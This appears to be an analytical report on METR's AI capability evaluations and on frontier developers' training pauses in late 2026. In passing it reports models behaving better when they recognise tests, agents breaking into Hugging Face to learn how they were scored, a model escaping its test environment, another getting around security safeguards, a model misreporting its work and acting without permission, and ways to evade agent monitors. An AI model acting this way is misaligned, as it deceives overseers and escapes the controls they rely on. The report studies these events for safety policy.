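METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January 2026, METR enlarged its test set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Within weeks, the new set was "nearly saturated", according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

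METR's estimates become imprecise when a model nearly saturates its tests. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A developer could not use that result to show that the model was below a 24-hour threshold.

METR has since added harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, but warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Part of the problem is the amount of skilled work required, since timing two experts on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. In January METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest.

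Some tests still find clear weaknesses in models. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But tasks like this need human judges, so evaluators cannot run them as often as automatically scored tests or compare the results as easily.

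Saturation is at least easy to see. Developers that relied on the same test will all know when it no longer supports their claims, so saturation is more likely to make them abandon those claims together than to let them keep making false ones.

### Weak methods of drawing out capability

Poor scaffolding, which can make a capable model fail, is harder to notice. Many evaluators now use Inspect, a free testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. When METR switched from its own software to Inspect, it compared five models on both and found that two, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better on the old software. For o3, the estimated time horizon was 94 minutes on the old software and 78 on Inspect.

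METR judged that the switch had little effect overall, and the gap for o3 nearly vanished on the enlarged set of tasks. Still, if every evaluator uses the same software, one weakness in it can lower several developers' scores without any of them noticing. Shared tools are spreading. METR (2026) has released Hawk, its platform for large-scale testing, to others, including at least one government unit.

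Evaluators also have to interpret what they see. METR (2026) cautioned that its time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on its judgement calls. If a second evaluator copied METR's rules for those calls, it would probably get a similar number whether or not the rules were right.

### Models that recognise a test

METR reported in early 2026 that AI systems are typically aware when people are testing them, can choose to behave better during a test, and do so. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of an early version of the model because it found so much awareness of testing that it thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without much more work.

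Developers train their models in similar ways, so the models may pick up similar habits. In August, METR found that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had mainly been trying to learn how their evaluation was scored.

Those agents seem to have acted to get better scores, whereas a model hiding a dangerous capability would aim for a worse one. There is therefore stronger evidence that awareness distorts tests of behaviour than that it leads models to hide abilities, which makes it a more immediate problem for trustworthiness arguments than for inability arguments. METR has improved its monitors for deliberate underperformance, but they would detect little if a model hid its abilities well.

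Several developers that now rely on safeguards would also lose their safety arguments if their models hid an ability to cause harm intentionally. The AI Security Institute expects safeguards arguments to keep using some inability claims, because a company that blocks dangerous requests from customers must still argue that its model lacks this ability.

### The dispute over METR's independence

Evaluators who share the same donors, friends and former employers may overlook the same problems, or be reluctant to report the ones they notice. METR has attracted most of this criticism because Amodei named it as a possible embedded evaluator.

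*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it cannot be. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside from an audit. METR also had only about 35 employees, compared with Anthropic's thousands, and Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time.

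Gyges also objects to METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth millions of dollars. Coefficient Giving, a major charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, paid for the organisation from which METR emerged. It also funded a programme at RAND, a research institute, that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to end up at METR but admits having no proof. The $10 million is about a seventh of the $71 million in commitments that METR reported raising in the six months to August 2026.

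METR replies that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It acknowledges the free tokens and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. Critics also objected that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended, Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*.

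Companies and safety officials also told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to testing models. Barnes, METR's founder, has said that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for the companies it assesses, because its staff must keep up with increasingly complex safety research.

Gyges is right that METR is small and that a company can dismiss it. METR's personal ties to Anthropic are a reason for suspicion but not evidence that it has softened a finding. Its staff have published unwelcome results about both Anthropic and OpenAI, including new ways to evade the systems each company uses to monitor its own agents. Still, Olson found that industry sceptics think METR's ties to Anthropic rule it out for competitors.

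The overlap between evaluators matters more for common-cause failure than METR's ties to any one company. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR, share donors, staff and board members. For example, one METR board member was a founding adviser to another evaluator, Transluce. A company that asks two such organisations for assessments may get less independent evidence than it appears to. However, two teams with the same donor can write very different tests, so a shared donor is weaker evidence of shared error than a shared test is.

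The forum has published a standard for independent evaluation, but Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also does little about evaluators who fear losing future access if they write a harsh report. That fear could affect every evaluator at once, because developers decide who gets access.

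### Too little access

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

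For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but a second evaluator could not fully check its reasoning from the published version.

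OpenAI kept more control over the report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave METR access to the model's raw step-by-step reasoning, but METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing.

An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is also an attractive target for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models from it in March and tried and failed to reach internal data in May. It believes they got no sensitive information. If attackers did steal those secrets, all the developers might cut off METR's access within days and lose the same outside check at once.

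### Withdrawn together or false together

If a researcher discovered that a better prompt doubles every model's score on a biology test that four developers have relied on, all four might have to withdraw their inability claims that week, even though no model had changed. This shared loss would be more sudden than any so far, since the companies' announcements have usually come months apart. It would also give them an obvious moment to stop together.

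The developers might be pausing unnecessarily, because a shared test can exaggerate danger as well as miss it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates derived from METR's time horizons with data from inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. Part of the gap may come from how these estimates convert scores on another index into time horizons, but the gap is large enough to make a single chart a poor trigger for a pause.

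If nobody discovers the flaw, all four false claims stand. Each company sees its rivals getting the same reassuring result and may take that as confirmation. Nothing triggers a pause, and a regulator who relies on the same test approves all four models. Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor would be especially vulnerable to this, because if it missed a problem at one developer, it would probably miss the same problem at the others.

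In 2026, at least one false capability claim may have stood for months. Anthropic had judged that its most capable models in mid-July were below its early-warning threshold for automated AI research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. At about the same time, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already met it. METR was able to raise its doubt because it had unusually deep access. This also counts against the view that METR's closeness to Anthropic makes it useless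 as an evaluator.

Credit-rating agencies experienced both outcomes in turn. Before 2008, the main agencies assumed that house prices would not fall sharply across the United States at once, and gave top ratings to thousands of securities backed by risky mortgages. When prices fell, the agencies downgraded these securities in bulk. The official US inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. The companies selling the securities paid for the ratings, whereas METR takes no fee, but agencies with a different source of income could still have made the same mistake about house prices.

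### Keeping the benefits of sharing

If every developer used its own evaluator and tests, rivals could not tell whether a higher score came from a stronger model or an easier test, so a joint pause with a common trigger would be almost impossible to run. There are also too few experts to give each company a separate team, and an evaluator who works with several companies can notice a problem they share.

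Independent replication would keep these benefits while catching some of the errors, and outsiders have begun to reanalyse METR's data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were less reliable, since a plausible systematic error in the human timings could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

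These studies test METR's statistics but not its tasks, so they would miss any dangerous skill that the tasks leave out. To catch such a skill, a second team would have to write its own tasks and try independently to draw out the model's abilities. In the earlier example, reducing the shared cause from 5% of cases to 1% would cut the chance that all four claims are wrong from one in 20 to about one in 100, while halving each company's separate errors would leave that chance at about one in 20.

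Evaluators can also combine methods that fail for different reasons, such as automated tests, trials with people and records of how staff use a model. But these methods also become less reliable over time. For example, METR measured how much AI speeds up programmers by having them do some tasks with it and some without. By early 2026 that method had become unreliable, because some programmers declined to take part or left out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

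Different funding would help if it brought in people with different assumptions. Besides METR, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture's staff may miss different things than the non-profits do, but the firm also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic concedes that independent evaluation has no settled funding system. Developers could pay a common levy to a body that chose their evaluators, perhaps the standards body they are planning, so that no developer could reward a lenient evaluator.

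Governments can pay for testing themselves, as Britain and the United States do, but government funding is not wholly separate from METR's. METR's donors include the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European Union's AI Office.

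## What the developers did after calling for a slowdown in 2026

Evaluators can report what they find inside a company, but the company still decides whether to stop. In the twelve weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, the leading developers had a chance to slow down, as their leaders said they wanted to. Anthropic and OpenAI had already lost inability arguments about both biology and hacking, so these weeks are the closest thing yet to a test of the competing predictions.

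### Nine hours of agreement

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, backed it an hour later. Altman followed at 12.30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m. In the posts that Berkowitz quotes, none of the three names a model that his company would delay.

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported on 16 September that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. In *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, Kitson (2026) reported that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, compared this to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades. The comparison suits shared standards better than a slowdown, because aircraft makers that share accident findings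 still release new aircraft at their own pace.

### OpenAI's eleven days

OpenAI had paused frontier training before any of these endorsements. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had done so, and moved resources to safety, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI paused again in September after an internal model got around security safeguards, so it must have restarted at least some of that work in between.

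OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*. OpenAI stopped both training its strongest models and using them internally, which went much further than holding back a product. Two days before training resumed, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model" (quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

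OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks after it happened. It said it had tightened its security and cut frontier training off from the internet (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). A rival that had also paused, and was relying on OpenAI's public statements to know when to restart, would have needlessly lost three weeks of training.

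Outsiders examined OpenAI's repairs. In the week of the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese news brief *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. The findings came out three weeks after OpenAI had decided that its new safeguards were good enough. They do not prove that OpenAI restarted too early, since any large computer system has some weaknesses.

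On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called this a delay, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the company had dropped the release. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead without asking the user's permission.

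This is the best example from these months of a company keeping to a safety standard at its own expense. OpenAI had a more capable product nearly ready to sell and gave it up because of its own researchers' tests. The sacrifice was fairly short, though, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, in mid-November. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked it second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

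### The White House accord

The day after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking into other systems.
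2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives all these reports and makes sure that repairs happen.

Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology and backed a rapid expansion of data centres. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

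Trump planned a board of about ten people to oversee the accord. He also said the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. That would be difficult if each auditor reported only to its own client's board. Still, the accord includes Meta, which had stayed out of the standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were planning. The White House also later set a deadline of 31 December for hiring auditors, and outsiders can check whether the companies meet it.

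### Google and SpaceXAI carry on

Google sped up. On 23 September, eleven days after Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that Gemini 4 was close to release (The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*). The model was then in early post-training, the stage when a developer adjusts a finished base model to behave reliably. Kavukcuoglu wanted to release early results as soon as possible and then improve the model quickly, according to IT之家's *谷歌确认新一代旗舰模型Gemini 4即将推出，有望不用等到年底* (2026). Google's engineers were already using Gemini 4 to run a coding tool.

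One week later, and one day after the accord, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Gemini 4 Carbon led a public ranking by the end of October. Google was careful about who got these models first, and it was still testing Gemini 4 and building its safeguards in late September. But there is no known announcement of a pause in its training or internal use.

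Google had a reason to hurry because it had fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and it had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but never released it. A company that is behind gains the most by working at full speed while the leaders slow down.

SpaceXAI does not seem to have delayed anything either. On 10 November, Musk said that its unreleased Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK. Even if he is wrong about the date, his prediction suggests that the company was not planning to slow down.

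### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic also kept releasing models at first, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Three weeks later, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Amodei said he could extend it if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by then.

*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic is using the delay to move more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It also reports that Anthropic's staff have repaired more than 18,000 security weaknesses in the company's own systems and built tightly restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal. Separately, Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule for frontier models, according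 to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

The delay applies only to pretraining, so Anthropic can still sell its existing models, train them further and use them for research. The new wait partly addresses this by keeping each new frontier model out of work on future models for 14 days after training. That is a real change from February, when Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to its staff after a 24-hour review. But if Anthropic trained four such models a year, the waits would total only 56 days, and researchers could keep using older models throughout.

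### How the acts compare

| Act | Joint or separate | How long it lasted | Who could check it | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsements of Amodei's essay | Separate posts | One day | Anyone could read them, but they set no limits | Little, until subscribers cited them in a lawsuit |
| Safety talks between Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Joint | Several weeks by mid-September, then continuing | The three companies | Staff time and some legal risk |
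| OpenAI's September pause | Separate | 11 days | OpenAI, with METR and Redwood Research examining its security | Up to 11 days of progress |
| OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | Separate | About seven weeks, until a successor came out | Anyone, because the model never went on sale | Several weeks of sales of a better model |
| White House accord | Joint | No end date | Auditors, who report to each company's own board | Auditing costs, but no loss of speed |
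| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Separate | At least six weeks | Anthropic and METR's embedded evaluators | Up to six weeks of progress, and the other work of over 100 staff |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Separate | Two weeks for each frontier model | Anthropic and METR's embedded evaluators | Two weeks of research with each new model |

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down sets them back against their rivals, but neither has published a figure for how much. The UK AI Security Institute's finding that ability in some areas doubles every eight months allows a rough estimate. At that rate, a company that made no progress for 11 days would have about 97% of the ability it would otherwise have had, and after six weeks without progress it would have about 89%. The true losses are probably smaller, because both companies kept doing other research.

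A leading company can bear these burdens by itself. They do not show whether any developer would stop alone for a year, which is closer to what Greenblatt thought a proper safety case would require.

### Which prediction fits best

The record fits the prediction of no collective slowdown better than the other three. None of the companies' joint actions limited how fast they could develop AI, and companies slowed down only when acting separately. No report shows two leading developers pausing at the same time. Google was preparing Gemini 4 during OpenAI's September pause, and OpenAI had resumed training a month before Anthropic's delay began.

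OpenAI and Anthropic each held back alone, if only for weeks, so critics who doubted that any company would do so were too pessimistic. Anthropic's delay is more surprising because no incident forced it. Amodei explained that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

The prediction that standards would fall has less support. OpenAI rejected a model it could have sold, even though Google was about to release a competitor. But the companies kept releasing more capable models, and each company judged whether its own safeguards were good enough, so a gradual decline in standards would be hard to see from outside.

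The case for government intervention has not had a fair test, because Congress could hardly have passed a law in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. VandeHei and Allen wrote that at the end of that period there were "no new laws, no real enforcement". Kitson reported in mid-September that the House was about to leave for the elections and would probably prioritize military spending when it returned. The government did bring six rival companies together within three weeks, which they had not managed by themselves, but it used the occasion to ask for audits rather than a slower pace.

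### Other explanations

Security incidents explain OpenAI's conduct at least as well as any shared loss of safety arguments. Both of its training pauses followed incidents with its own models, and the August pause came before Amodei's essay. If companies pause because of incidents, developers that lose their inability arguments together will still pause at different times, each after an incident with its own models.

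Stock market plans are a weaker explanation. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. A reputation for caution may have helped sell those shares, so sceptics have some reason to discount the September essay. The delay is harder to discount, because Anthropic announced it eleven days after trading began, when it could no longer affect the offering price. Altman said in an interview on 11 September that OpenAI was giving up a 2026 listing, at least for the time being. This was the day before the essay, so he was not responding to Amodei.

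The companies also had reason to think about voters. Amodei published his essay about seven weeks before the midterm elections, and David Sacks suggested that the calls for a slowdown might be an "election-season psyop". But Anthropic announced its delay and OpenAI published its memo on shared limits on the same day, nearly four weeks after the vote. The election result may have increased the pressure on both companies, because the Democrats who will control Congress from January are more likely to regulate them.

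Fear of lawsuits could explain why the delays were separate. Six days after the endorsements, subscribers sued the companies over an alleged agreement to slow down. After that, each company had good reason to decide on its own and to say so. This makes the lack of a joint pause weaker evidence that the companies were unwilling to stop together. But the law did not prevent Google or SpaceXAI from pausing alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

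Anthropic's choice about whether to extend the delay will be harder in January, because rivals' newer models will already be on sale or close to release, and Amodei will have public shareholders to answer to.
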